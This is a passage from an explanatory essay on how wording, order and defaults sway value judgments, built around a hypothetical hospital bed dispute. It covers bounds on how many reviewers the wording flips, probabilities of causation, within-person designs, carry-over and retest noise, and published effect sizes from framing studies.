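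The 14-point reversal among doctors could easily be chance, since only 50 of them saw each version. A real reversal in a subgroup would refute the assumption, but finding none would not confirm it, because opposite flips could still cancel out among the doctors themselves.

### What the consistent choosers think

If the one-direction assumption holds, the hospital can find out what reviewers think when the wording does not sway them, even though it cannot tell who they are. A *consistent chooser* is a person who would give the same verdict under every version tested. "Take" discourages a yes, so the 44 per cent who said yes to it would also have said yes to "give". Similarly, the 38 per cent who said no to "give" would also have said no to "take". Random assignment makes both figures estimates for the whole pool of reviewers. Consistent choosers therefore make up 44 + 38 = 82 per cent of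 it, and the share of them who favour moving the patient is

p2 / (p2 + 1 − p1) = 44/82, or about 54 per cent.

This is Goldin and Reck's central result. They also derive its margin of error in the *Online Appendix* to the working paper (2018). With 100 reviewers per version, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 45 to 62 per cent, so the hospital cannot be sure that most consistent choosers favour B.

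If some reviewers flip the other way, the formula gives a figure that is too close to 50 per cent. A reviewer who would say yes only to "take" is counted as a consistent yes if she reads "take" and as a consistent no if she reads "give". Such reviewers add equally to both counts, so removing them would move the share further from 50 per cent. Sampling error aside, at least 54 per cent of the truly consistent choosers therefore favour B, although there would be fewer of them than the formula gives.

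The calculation assumes that people who answer consistently are expressing their real preferences. Goldin and Reck warn that this assumption fails when another bias affects both versions. If both of the hospital's wordings described B's condition first, a reviewer swayed by that order might say yes to both and count as consistent.

Consistent choosers may also differ from the other 18 per cent of reviewers. If those others all really favoured A, overall support for B would be 44 per cent, and if they all favoured B it would be 62 per cent, so the majority could go either way. Without the one-direction assumption, the range is 6 to 100 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that most people could prefer one option even when a majority chose the other under every version.

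Some of these reviewers may have no view to discover, because their values do not rank the options. Goldin and Reck say that anyone who thinks this is true of all inconsistent choosers need only find the consistent choosers' preferences. Averaging the results from the two versions is not equivalent to using those preferences alone. In Goldin and Reck's example, voters in a referendum receive one of two wordings at random. Voters swayed by the wording split evenly between yes and no, which pulls the total towards 50 per cent and could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority.

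#### The pension data

Goldin and Reck tried the method on 9,887 employees of an American health-care and insurance firm. In April 1998 the firm began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, with the right to leave, instead of asking them to sign up. Participation was 49.1 per cent among people hired in the year before the change and 85.9 per cent among those hired in the year after. The firm had not assigned anyone at random, but the two cohorts were similar in pay, age, sex and ethnicity. Participation was also higher under automatic enrolment in every demographic group that Goldin and Reck checked, as the one-direction assumption requires.

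On that assumption, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of these preferred to be in the plan. The share of all employees who preferred it could be anywhere from 49.1 to 85.9 per cent. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck had to make further assumptions about the people who followed the default:

| Assumption about inconsistent employees | Inconsistent who prefer the plan | All who prefer the plan |
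|---|---|---|
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and ethnicity | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they care less about the decision | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The first assumption is doubtful, because the best-paid employees were more consistent than the worst-paid and also keener on the plan. The third assumption rests on a model in which people override a default only if they care enough to bother. Reviewers may behave this way too, if those with strong views about intensive care ignore the wording and those who find the case close follow it. The consistent choosers' preferences would then be a poor guide to the others'.

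The inferred preferences fit one independent fact. Employees had to stay two years to keep the employer's contributions, and the groups that seemed to want the plan most were also the most likely to stay that long. There is no comparable check for a question about who should have a hospital bed.

#### A test against a version with no default

*Time is Knowledge* (2024) compared the method with a version that had no default. About 600 people stated whether they would accept a COVID-19 vaccination. The share who declined was 34.2 per cent when the default was no appointment, 30.3 per cent when it was an appointment, and 33.5 per cent when nothing was preselected. Goldin and Reck's formula predicts 31.5 per cent for the last group if consistent and inconsistent people have the same preferences. The plain average of the two default versions is 32.3 per cent.

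The paper's own method, which uses response times, came closest with 33.8 per cent. It assumes that undecided people take equally long to accept either answer when it is preselected, and it uses that time to separate people who prefer one option from people who prefer the other. But the two defaults produced shares only 4 percentage points apart, with about 200 people in each group, so chance could explain the differences in accuracy. The experiment is too small to show which method would work best for a hospital.

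### Did the wording cause a particular verdict?

The nurse said yes to "give B the bed", as do 62 in every 100 reviewers shown that wording. Under the one-direction assumption, 44 of those 62 would also have said yes to "take" and the other 18 would have said no, so the chance that the wording caused her yes is 18/62, or 29 per cent. The assumption also implies that any reviewer who said no to "give" would have said no to "take", so the wording caused none of the no verdicts. A comparison with a third wording could give different figures.

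Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, call this quantity the *probability of necessity*. It is the probability that an event would not have happened without a given cause, when both the cause and the event did occur. Without the one-direction assumption, random assignment gives only a range. For a yes to the first version it is

max(0, p1 − p2)/p1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p1, 1 − p2)/p1.

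The same reasoning applies to the other verdicts:

| Verdict | Chance the wording caused it, if flips go one way | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to "give" | 18/62 = 29% | 29–90% |
| No to "give" | 0% | 0–100% |
| Yes to "take" | 0% | 0–86% |
| No to "take" | 18/56 = 32% | 32–100% |

*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) notes that such ranges are often wide, because random assignment does not restrict how a person's responses under two conditions are related.

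Demaree-Cotton recognised that the chance depends on the frame and the answer, but recommended using the average, here 18 per cent, for everyone, because people outside a laboratory seldom know whether a frame is present or which answer it favours. A hospital that records which version each reviewer saw knows both, so it has no reason to assign the same average chance to a suspect yes and a safe no.

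By Tian and Pearl's formula, if a framing more than doubles the share of yeses, it probably caused any given yes under that framing, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. Courts have often used the same reasoning to hold a product responsible for an illness when it more than doubles the risk. The share of yeses is only 1.4 times as high with "give" as with "take", so under the one-direction assumption, the nurse would probably have said yes anyway. Without that assumption, 29 per cent is only the lower bound on the probability of necessity, so the framing could still be the more likely explanation.

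The answer also depends on whom the hospital compares her with. In the first case in the earlier table, 94 per cent of nurses said yes to "give" and 78 per cent to "take". On the one-direction assumption, the chance that the wording caused a nurse's yes to "give" is therefore 17 per cent. Among doctors, 30 per cent said yes to "give" and 10 per cent to "take", so the chance is 67 per cent. Each figure describes the average member of a group, not one person's mind, and dividing the group further by ward or experience would change it again.

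Tian and Pearl found that data on what people choose for themselves can sometimes show how many outcomes a treatment caused when an experiment alone can't. In their invented example, a trial assigns a drug at random, and 16 in 1,000 patients die with it and 14 in 1,000 without it. That suggests the drug caused only one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-users account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without it.

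*Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) gives another example in which the totals do not change, but data of this kind show substantial movement in both directions. A hospital could use the idea only if reviewers sometimes chose their own version, for instance by setting which patient their screen describes first.

All of these calculations also assume that each reviewer would always give the same answer to a given version. Some people would answer the same version differently on another day, and only asking reviewers about the same version more than once can show how many.

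### Several levers at once

The hospital may want to test order and default as well as wording. In a *factorial design*, it creates a version for every combination of settings and gives each reviewer one of them at random. With two wordings, two orders and 50 reviewers for each of the four versions, the results might look like this:

| | B described first | A described first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
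| Yes to "give" | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| Yes to "take" | 46% | 42% | 44% |
| Difference | 24 points | 12 points | 18 points |

Every reviewer contributes to both comparisons, so the design needs 200 people, while two separate experiments of the same precision would need 400. The wording and order comparisons each set 100 reviewers against 100 others. The order effect is 58 − 48 = 10 points.

A factorial design can also reveal an *interaction*, where the effect of one lever depends on the setting of another. Here the wording has twice as large an effect when B comes first, 24 points instead of 12, so the interaction is 12 points. Each of the four shares rests on only 50 people, so the 95 per cent interval for the interaction is wide, from about −15 to 39 points, and the result could easily be due to chance. To measure an interaction as precisely as the average effect of a lever, the hospital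 would need four times as many reviewers.

Adding versions makes the flip share harder to determine. At most 42 per cent of reviewers would say yes to all four versions, since only 42 per cent said yes to the least favourable one. At most 30 per cent would say no to all four, since only 30 per cent said no to the most favourable one. At least 28 per cent must therefore change their verdict between versions, but the upper bound is now 100 per cent. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends Tian and Pearl's bounds to causes with more than two values, which the hospital would need to attribute verdicts among several versions.

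Goldin and Reck's method also applies here, under the stronger assumption that each lever pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, whatever the settings of the others. The assumption would fail if preselecting an answer made people more likely to choose it when it came first but less likely when it came second. If it holds, the hospital can compare the two extreme versions, "give" with B first and "take" with A first. Consistent choosers are then 42 + 30 = 72 per cent of reviewers, and 58 per cent of these consistent choosers favour moving the patient.

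The total number of people whom several framing effects could sway depends on whether the effects act on the same people. Demaree-Cotton raises the worry that a judgment outside the laboratory may face several frames at once, and said in 2014 that she knew of no research on how they combine. Suppose wording, order and default could each change the verdicts of 20 per cent of reviewers. If the same people are susceptible to all three, the total is 20 per cent. If susceptibility to one is unrelated to susceptibility to the others, it is about 49 per cent, and if no one is susceptible to more than one, it is 60 per cent. These totals leave out interactions, in which two effects together might sway someone whom neither would sway alone.

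When there are many versions, the largest gap between any two tends to overstate the effect of framing, because the highest and lowest shares of yeses are probably extreme partly by luck. If the versions made no difference, the highest and lowest of four groups of 50 reviewers would still differ by about 15 points on average. With eight groups of 25, they would differ by about 28 points, which is as large as the biggest gap in the table above. Even with two groups of 100, chance produces an average gap of nearly 6 points, so an estimated minimum flip share will almost never be zero. Comparing many small subgroups inflates the estimate in the same way.

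The hospital can avoid this upward bias by choosing which two versions to compare before it collects any verdicts. If it doesn't know which two to choose, it can use half of the reviewers to find the two versions whose verdicts differ most and the other half to measure the gap between them. The estimate from the second half avoids the bias but is less precise. Few hospitals could find enough reviewers to do this for a single bed.

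## What does asking the same person every version add?

Separate groups left the hospital's flip share anywhere between 18 and 94 per cent, because no reviewer answered both wordings. A *within-person* test puts both wordings to every reviewer and counts those who change their verdict. Suppose that 100 reviewers answer "give B the bed" and, some time later, "take the bed from A", and that the first question has no influence on the second answer:

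| | Yes to "take" | No to "take" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to "give" | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| No to "give" | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The totals match the earlier ones, but the hospital can now fill in the four inner cells. Twenty-four reviewers changed their verdict between versions, 21 in the direction of the overall effect and 3 against it.

Even so, 24 per cent is not yet a reliable flip share. The first question may well influence the second answer, and this *carry-over* can create flips or hide them. Some reviewers would also have changed their answers even if the hospital had used the same words both times. These changes have nothing to do with framing, but in the table they look exactly like flips. The rate at which they occur is called *retest disagreement*.

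### The case for counting individual flips

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argued that research on moral judgment needs this kind of test. They wrote that earlier experiments on moral framing had all compared separate groups, and that several philosophers and psychologists had concluded from them that many moral judgments are unreliable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong objected that comparing separate groups cannot by itself show how far framing effects extend. A judgment's reliability depends on how often the frame changes a person's answer, and the totals reveal little about that, as the hospital's wide bounds show.

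They therefore tested four types of moral framing effect on the same participants, and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. This conclusion is less reassuring than Demaree-Cotton's average, which counts the gap between groups as the full share of people whose verdicts flip.

Asking each person twice also lets researchers study who changes their answer. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) showed that moral judgments can reverse completely when people express them through a different task. Among people who did both tasks, susceptibility to reversal was correlated with scores for "faith in intuition". Researchers could not have calculated that correlation with separate groups, because they would not have known which participants had reversed.

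### How the first question changes the second answer

A reviewer who has already answered "give B the bed" may remember her answer when she sees "take the bed from A" and repeat it rather than think the case through again. She may also want to look consistent, especially if her employer will see both answers. If she notices that only the verb has changed, she may guess what the hospital is testing and give the answer she thinks it wants, which researchers call a demand effect.

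These pressures can make a person's two judgments more alike or more different. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019), which showed each participant two framings of the same video, calls the first a halo effect and the second a contrast effect. The wish to be consistent produces a halo effect. A contrast effect could occur if reading "take" straight after "give" made A's loss more vivid than reading "take" alone would.

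*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear weapons, argues that a within-person test is stricter because an effect has to overcome the pressure to be consistent before it shows up. It also cites a large study that found little sign of demand effects. The argument works if the hospital only wants to know whether wording matters, but not if it wants to know how many verdicts the wording changed, because the count misses any reviewer who hides her change of mind.

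Suppose that 200 reviewers answer both questions, half of them starting with each wording:

| | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to "give" | 62% | 56% |
| Yes to "take" | 44% | 50% |
| Difference | 18 points | 6 points |

The first answers form an ordinary experiment with separate groups, and later rounds can't affect them. In the second round, the people who read "give" are those who began with "take". Some reviewers in both groups stick to their earlier verdicts, so the difference shrinks to 6 points. Averaging the two rounds would give 12 points, a third less than the real effect of 18.

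Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, worked out when averaging is safe. Let τ be the framing effect. Let δ be the average carry-over into "give" from having read "take" first, minus the average carry-over into "take" from having read "give" first. Then

- the first answers estimate τ,
- the second answers estimate τ + δ,
- the average of the two estimates τ + δ/2.

In the example, the carry-overs are −6 and +6 points, so δ is −12 and the average comes to 18 − 6 = 12.

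The average is therefore correct whenever the two carry-overs are equal, even if neither is zero. If reviewers were 5 points more likely to say yes the second time, whichever wording they had read first, the second answers would be 67 and 49 per cent and the difference would still be 18 points. But equal carry-overs can still distort the count of flips, because a reviewer who goes from no to yes because the case has become familiar appears in the table as someone swayed by the wording.

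#### Is the extra precision worth it?

Asking the same person every version makes estimates more precise. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) recommended repeated questioning whenever possible, after six studies in which it increased precision substantially and introduced little or no bias. One study asked respondents how much they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". Liu and Zhang reanalysed the answers of 453 of these respondents. Using first answers alone, the estimate is that "welfare" lowered support by 0.29 points on a three-point scale, with a standard error of 0.070. Using both answers, the estimate is 0.28 points, with a standard error of 0.033. To halve the standard error with first answers alone, the researchers would have needed about four times as many people.

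Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler then ran six classic experiments on 13,163 American adults, in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They favoured repeated questioning for most purposes. But according to Liu and Zhang, they also found that it produced smaller effects than asking once, as one would expect if some people stick to their first answers.

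As a precaution, researchers often test for carry-over and use the second answers only if they find none. Liu and Zhang advise against this. They proved that, under mild conditions, the test is less able to detect unequal carry-over than the first answers are to detect the framing effect. To demonstrate the danger, they subtracted 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone in the welfare data who had read "welfare" first. The distortion was about 70 per cent as large as the effect, but the test result was still not significant. They recommend arguing from the subject matter that the two carry-overs should be about equal, and then reporting how unequal they would have to be to overturn the conclusion. That argument would be hard to make for a hospital whose reviewers know their colleagues can see their answers.

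#### Reducing carry-over

The hospital should randomly choose which version each reviewer reads first. If everyone read "give" first, the hospital could not separate the effect of the verb from the effect of being asked again. It should also report the first answers separately, because comparing them estimates the framing effect with the fewest assumptions.

Placing other questions between the two versions makes the repetition harder to notice. In the kidney experiments described below, researchers hid six repeated cases among 60 in each session. In the robot study, researchers told participants in a note between the framings that the next scenario was entirely new, although the video was the same. Changing names or other incidental details can also help, as long as nobody could think them relevant to the decision.

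A longer delay weakens memory of the first question, but it doesn't remove all of that question's effects. The change of principle that Horne, Powell and Hummel produced with the transplant case was still there six hours later. More participants also drop out when the delay is longer. In one kidney study, 1,410 people took part, but only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Those who stay may be more patient or interested than those who leave, and perhaps more consistent.

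The hospital also cannot make patient B wait a week for the second round. It can instead run the test on closed cases with the identifying details removed, or on invented ones, but reviewers may take less care when no patient's treatment depends on the answer.

### How often people change their answer to an unchanged question

A year after their framing study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured retest disagreement directly in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). They asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should act, then rated the dilemmas again six to eight days later. Each person read the dilemmas in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed, to make the first round harder to recall.

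Depending on the dilemma, 8 to 20 per cent of participants (14 per cent on average) moved from one side of the scale to the other. Between the second round and a third, which 241 people completed, the average was 12 per cent. Few reversals were slight. The average reversal between the first two rounds was 3.6 points, and the smallest possible is 2, from just below the midpoint to just above it. About 11 per cent of ratings also moved onto or off the midpoint, labelled "Neither". A hospital that accepts only yes or no would force these people to choose, and some would presumably choose differently each time.

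Most of the reversals seem to come from people who are nearly undecided on a dilemma and answer it differently on different days. Participants who had reasons for changing would be expected to keep their new view, but those who changed between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change again. Only 16 per cent said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two rounds. That figure may miss some reasoned changes, because people do not always know why they changed.

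The inconsistency was also widespread. Over the first two rounds, 54 per cent of participants reversed at least one of their six judgments, but only about 5 per cent reversed more than two. The hospital therefore could not eliminate retest disagreement by dismissing a few erratic reviewers.

#### Kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied choices closer to the hospital's. Participants read about two patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices came up in every session. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed answers from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

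People hardly ever changed their answer to a case that almost everyone agreed about. For controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues report that answers changed 10 to 18 per cent of the time, although their results for individual cases range only from 10 to 14 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer to all six repeated cases every time.

These percentages give the share of a person's answers that depart from her more frequent choice, which is different from retest disagreement as defined here. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions and patient B in two is 20 per cent unstable by this measure, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of her answers (36 per cent) disagree. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report for the second study imply that two answers from the same person to a controversial case would differ roughly a fifth of the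 time.

That figure is probably too high for a question that stays exactly the same, because the researchers shuffled which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features. Someone who always chose the patient on the left would look inconsistent, even though she would answer any one layout the same way every time. The figure therefore includes both ordinary inconsistency and the effects of layout. If the hospital used a shuffled retest to measure noise, it would count part of the order effect as noise and then subtract it.

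Carelessness does not seem to explain much of the instability. In the second study, participants saw a box asking them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. On one controversial case, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than over their other answers (9.1 seconds).

Difficulty explains more. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, then calculated how close the two patients were by her own standards. Participants changed their answers more often when the patients were closer. An AI system that escalates cases when it cannot tell what people would value will tend to escalate close ones, so retest disagreement among escalated questions may be at the upper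 end of these results. However, no one in these experiments answered an actual escalation.

#### Noise or a change of mind?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent and was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They also shuffled the layout, so their figures have the same ambiguity.

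In their larger sample, some people came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave to each. Keswani and colleagues point out that the first pattern could come from fatigue or from people working out what they care about. The early answers are the better guide to a person's values if the cause is fatigue, and the later ones are better if it is learning. Choices alone cannot show which it is, so the hospital would also have to ask reviewers for their reasons.

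#### When everyone drifts together

Repeating a question can also reveal a drift that affects a whole group. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate a research idea from a published paper on a scale from 0 to 10, then rate it again after a median of 23 days. The average rose by 0.44 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift. Individual ratings were much less steady. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one researcher's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before they could be confident that her opinion had really changed.

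The repeated idea also served as a control. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI system to the researchers' first ratings and used it to select a new set of AI-generated ideas. The new set scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more, so the higher score is not good evidence that the new ideas were better. Similarly, if the hospital asked everyone about "give" in March and "take" in April, it could be wrong to attribute the whole change in answers to the verb.

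### Subtracting ordinary inconsistency

Retest disagreement can be as large as many framing effects, so the hospital has to account for it before interpreting the 24 changed verdicts. Suppose each reviewer has some probability of saying yes to each wording, *g* for "give" and *t* for "take". If *g* is 0.7, she would say yes to "give" on seven days out of ten. Suppose also that her answers are independent given these probabilities, so giving one answer doesn't make her more or less likely to repeat it next time.

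She gives different verdicts on the two wordings if she says yes to one and no to the other. The probability of this is

g(1 − t) + t(1 − g) = g + t − 2gt.

If she answers "give" twice, the probability that she disagrees with herself is 2g(1 − g). For "take" it is 2t(1 − t). The average of these two is

g + t − g² − t².

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

g² − 2gt + t² = (g − t)².

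Averaged over all reviewers, this means that

disagreement across versions − average retest disagreement = mean of (g − t)².

The right-hand side is the mean squared change in a reviewer's probability of saying yes. It is zero if wording makes no difference to anyone, in which case reviewers disagree with themselves as often when they see two different versions as when they see the same version twice.

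Suppose that 13 per cent of reviewers change their answer when they see "give" twice, and 15 per cent when they see "take" twice. The average retest disagreement is 14 per cent, close to what Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for dilemmas. Disagreement across the two wordings was 24 per cent, so the mean squared change in a reviewer's probability of saying yes is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. Its square root is about 0.32, so a typical reviewer's probability differs by about 32 percentage points between the wordings.

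The remaining 10 per cent is not the share of reviewers whom the wording swayed. A mean square of 0.10 could arise if every reviewer shifted by 32 points, or if one reviewer in ten went from certain yes to certain no and the rest did not move. The second case is impossible here, because it would change the hospital's total by at most 10 points and the total changed by 18. Given these figures, the average shift, ignoring direction, must be between 18 and 32 points.

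The same calculation also tests the one-direction assumption. If "give" never makes anyone less likely to say yes, every shift lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it cannot make it larger. The mean squared change then cannot exceed the framing effect of 0.18. The hospital's figure of 0.10 is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it. A figure clearly above 0.18 would have shown that "give" made some reviewers less likely to say yes.

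Three reviewers said yes to "take" and no to "give", but that is no evidence that anyone reacted against the word "give". Even if the wording had no effect, a retest disagreement of 14 per cent would produce about seven changes in each direction. For the same reason, one changed verdict is weak evidence about an individual. If the nurse says yes to "give" and later no to "take", the wording may have swayed her, or she may find the case close and have decided it differently the second time.

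The correction needs a fairly large sample. If 100 reviewers answered both wordings and another 100 answered one wording twice, the 95 per cent interval for the mean squared change would run from just below zero to 0.21. With 400 in each group, it would run from about 0.05 to 0.15, which corresponds to typical shifts of roughly 21 to 39 points.

### What memory does to the correction

The formula depends on a reviewer's answers being independent of each other. They are not independent if she recognises the case and copies her earlier answer, because she then cannot disagree with herself, however uncertain she was the first time. If equal numbers of reviewers did this in both parts of the test, the correction would be too small. For example, if half copied, the 24 and 14 per cent would fall to 12 and 7, and the typical shift would appear to be 22 points instead of 32.

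Unequal copying is worse, because it can produce an apparent framing effect where none exists. People are more likely to recognise a question repeated word for word than one that has been reworded. Suppose the wording has no influence and the true disagreement is 14 per cent in both parts. If half the reviewers copy their earlier answer to the identical question, retest disagreement falls to 7 per cent. If only a quarter copy when the verb has changed, disagreement across versions falls to 10.5 per cent. The difference of 3.5 percentage points would wrongly suggest a typical shift of 19 points.

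The delay between answers must also be the same in both parts. Someone who answers twice in one afternoon is in much the same mood and remembers much the same experiences both times, so she will usually disagree with herself less than someone who answers a week apart. If the hospital measured retest disagreement over an hour and disagreement across versions over a week, it would mistake ordinary variation over the week for an effect of the verb.

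Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's third round offers some support for the idea that each person has a roughly steady probability. People with a steady probability should keep changing their answers from round to round when the question is close for them, as many participants did. Keswani and colleagues' results count against the idea, because some of their participants changed how they decided as the sessions went on. If a reviewer settles on a firm view after her first answer, her probability has changed, and the formula is only an approximation.

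### A design that separates the effects

The hospital can estimate the framing effect, retest disagreement and carry-over together by assigning reviewers at random to four groups:

| Group | First question | Second question | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Give" | "Take" | 200 |
| 2 | "Take" | "Give" | 200 |
| 3 | "Give" | "Give" | 200 |
| 4 | "Take" | "Take" | 200 |

Each reviewer's first version is chosen at random, so comparing the first answers of all 800 gives the ordinary framing effect. If that effect is 18 points, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 25. Groups 1 and 2 then answer the question again in the other wording, which shows how often a person's answers differ across versions. Groups 3 and 4 answer it again in the same wording, which shows how often answers change without any reframing. The hospital averages this retest disagreement over the two wordings and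 subtracts it from the disagreement across versions.

The design also lets researchers check directly for carry-over, the effect of the first question on the second answer. Groups 2 and 3 both finish with "give", but only group 2 began with "take". If 56 per cent of group 2 and 62 per cent of group 3 say yes at the end, the first question probably affected the second answer. Groups 1 and 4 allow the same comparison for "take". Liu and Zhang warn that these comparisons may miss a modest carry-over, so finding no sign of it would not justify averaging the two rounds. The first answers should remain the main estimate whatever the comparisons show.

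Everything except the verb should be the same in all four groups, including the delay, the other cases in the queue, the order of the two patients and any preselected answer. If the hospital changes the patients' names to make the repetition less obvious, it should change them in every group. It should not shuffle the layout between rounds, as the kidney experiments did, unless it wants to test layout.

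At the end, the hospital should ask reviewers whether they recognised the case and, if so, whether they remembered their answer. If recognition is much more common in groups 3 and 4, the correction probably exaggerates the effect of wording. Dropping everyone who recognised the case would not fully fix this, because people who forget the case may have cared less about it, and the two parts of the test could lose different kinds of people. Reporting the result with and without those who recognised the case would at least show how much it depends on memory.

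Few hospitals have 800 reviewers. A hospital with 20 could have each reviewer judge the same 40 closed cases twice, with a random quarter of her cases following each of the four patterns. That also yields 800 pairs of answers, but they provide less information than 800 pairs from different people, because answers from the same reviewer or about the same case tend to be similar. The result would be an average over the 40 cases, so it could hide a case in which the wording changed nearly every verdict if it changed none in the other 39.

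## How far do wording, order and defaults move value judgments?

A hospital with too few reviewers to measure a framing effect has to use published experiments to estimate how much wording, order or defaults are likely to matter. Hundreds of these experiments exist, but most asked volunteers to judge invented cases.

### From effect sizes to percentage points

Some experiments record yes-or-no answers and others record ratings on a scale. To compare them, researchers use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If ratings average 4.5 under one version and 4 under the other, with a standard deviation of 2, then d is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

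To turn d into votes, suppose that each reviewer leans more or less strongly towards moving the patient, that these leanings follow a bell curve, and that a reviewer says yes if her leaning is above some threshold. Changing the version shifts the whole curve by d standard deviations. If the yeses average 50 per cent across the two versions, the gap between them is

gap = 2Φ(d/2) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. A d of 0.50 then means about 60 per cent yeses under one version and 40 under the other, a gap of 20 points. A d of 0.22 gives 9 points. Other common conversions give somewhat larger gaps, up to 25 and 11 points. The hospital's invented gap of 18 points corresponds to a d of about 0.46.

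The same d changes fewer verdicts when most people agree. If 95 per cent of reviewers say yes under one version, a d of 0.50 against that answer lowers the share to 87 per cent, and a d of 0.22 lowers it to 92 per cent.

The hospital needs just under 100 reviewers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point gap on an evenly split question, and about 480 per version to have the same chance of detecting a 9-point gap.

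### Lives saved and lives lost

Those two values of d come from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), the largest review of wording effects on moral judgments. It combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options by their good results in one version and by their bad results in the other, as the disease problem does. The review included medical decisions made for somebody else but excluded patients' decisions about their own care, so a reviewer's verdict on the hospital bed would fit its definition of a moral judgment.

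The average effect between separate groups was 0.50, but McDonald and colleagues found signs that journals had published striking results and left out others. Small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, and many results fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. To correct for this, they used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the results are symmetrical around their average. The correction added 93 studies and lowered the average to 0.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

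The correction is rough. It assumes that missing studies caused the lopsided pattern, but small experiments could also have found larger effects because they used different questions or participants. At least one large experiment also found a much bigger effect than 0.22. In a study described below, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave versions of the disease problem to 1,378 academics and found a gap of at least 40 points. Gaines's version about reopening after COVID restrictions produced a gap of only 5 points.

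Even without a correction, the average is a poor guide to any one question. McDonald and colleagues estimate that the true effects vary between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.32. If these effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, 95 per cent lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. On an evenly split question, such effects range from 5 percentage points in the unexpected direction to 42 in the expected one.

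McDonald and colleagues also looked for features that make the effect larger or smaller:

| Comparison | Average d | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / other participants | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| Online / in person | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |
| Original disease problem / all other cases | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |

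The last two rows matter most for the hospital. About 85 per cent of the results come from the disease problem or a close variant, such as one with a different number of lives or a different catastrophe, and only about 36 concern anything else. The variants averaged 0.53, but the variants and those 36 results together averaged 0.46, so the 36 must have averaged less, perhaps around 0.3 if every result counts equally and before any correction for publication bias. A dispute over a bed involves no gamble, so it belongs with these less studied cases.

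### Changing a single term

The choice of moral term in a question seems to matter less. O'Hara and colleagues compared four adjectives and found that average disapproval across all the cases ranged only from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong" on a nine-point scale. Individual ratings of a case typically had a standard deviation of about 2.5, so this difference would change about 6 verdicts in 100 on an evenly split question.

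O'Hara and colleagues found no effect of wording for lying, moral luck or the comparison of harmful with merely offensive acts. The effect was clearest for disgusting behaviour, where adding the word "morally" lowered disapproval of unconventional eating from 4.09 to 3.37. Wording never moved the average rating of disgusting or victimless acts across the midpoint of the scale, so they infer that it changed the strength of people's judgments but not whether they approved. That is probably right for most participants, but some may have crossed the midpoint even though the average did not.

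A medical label can have a larger effect. Amber Barnato and Robert Arnold ran a simulation in which about 250 people imagined that a parent or spouse was in intensive care. An actor playing the doctor asked whether to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped. The palliative-care blog GeriPal reports that 61 per cent chose resuscitation when the alternative was called "do not resuscitate", compared with 49 per cent when it was called "allow natural death". The difference is only just distinguishable from chance, but an earlier experiment, *"Allow natural death" versus "do not resuscitate"* (2008), also found that people were more willing to endorse the option under the gentler name.

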